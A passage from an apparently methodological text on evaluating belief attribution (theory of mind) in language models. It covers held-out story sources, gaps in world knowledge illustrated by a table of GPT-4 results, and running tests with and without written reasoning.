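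Holding some sources back would be more informative. The defender could see the results for the ice and phone stories and write as many rules as necessary, but would then have to predict the results for the ring and the two names. Researchers can restrict models in the same way by giving them worked examples from some sources and testing them on others.

Researchers can also combine sources. Suppose a cousin phones Tariq to say that the red tin is empty, and he then opens the green one and finds it empty too. He should conclude that the ring is in the white tin. The hearsay rule does not apply here, because nobody has told him where the ring is. Seeing, testimony, inference and expectation can combine in six pairs, and each pair can occur in many different stories. A defender could cover them all with one general procedure that works out what follows from everything a person has seen, heard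 and expects, but that procedure would be very close to belief attribution.

### Failures might come from gaps in world knowledge

The control questions detect when a model doesn't know that ice melts, but a model can also lack knowledge about people. Pi and colleagues examined this with a story about Anna, who finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam". GPT-4 correctly concluded only 20% of the time that she loves eating ice cream. They then added or changed a few words of the story at a time to find out which step GPT-4 was missing.

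| Change to the story | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The container is one "that anyone can see inside of" | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

GPT-4 seems not to have inferred that someone who looks at something will recognise it, and telling it that the container was easy to see into made no difference. The version about the label is a particularly good control because it is just as long and mentions recognition. The same change helped GPT-3.5 much less, raising its score from 22% to 54%.

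Still, saying that Anna recognises what is inside comes close to stating her belief, so GPT-4 may have improved because it had little left to infer. A missing step is easier to identify when the added sentence doesn't contain the answer. For Petra, one could add that people usually believe a flatmate who is at home, and for Ines, that she knows how quickly ice melts. If a model passes only with such sentences, it can probably use the evidence it is given about a person, but can't be relied on to supply the missing step itself.

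### Written reasoning might bypass the internal test

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model might write "Ines knows that ice melts, so she expects water" and then copy "water" from its own text. A test of the model's internals that uses only direct answers would miss this.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* shows how much the prompt can affect scores. Two base Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, had to say what one character thinks another believes. With ordinary worked examples, they scored 11% and 37%. When the prompt had them write down what the second character believes, and then how the first character sees it, they scored 99% and 100%. Researchers who tested only direct answers would have concluded that these models couldn't do the task.

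Researchers should therefore run the behavioural tests both with and without written reasoning. The prompt shouldn't include a worked example of the reasoning, because Gandhi and colleagues found that imitating one was enough to solve most of BigToM. When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can edit it, for example by changing "she expects water" to "she expects ice", and let the model continue. If the final answer changes, the model is using the written belief. If it stays the same, the answer probably comes from somewhere else, and the internal test becomes relevant again.

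A correct answer that depends on written steps can still be good evidence of belief attribution if the steps also work for sources of belief that the model hasn't had examples of. People sometimes need to talk through who knows what, and we don't conclude from this that they lack the concept of belief. Researchers can also edit a closed model's written reasoning if its developer shows it and lets them supply a changed version, whereas the subspace test requires access to the model's activations.
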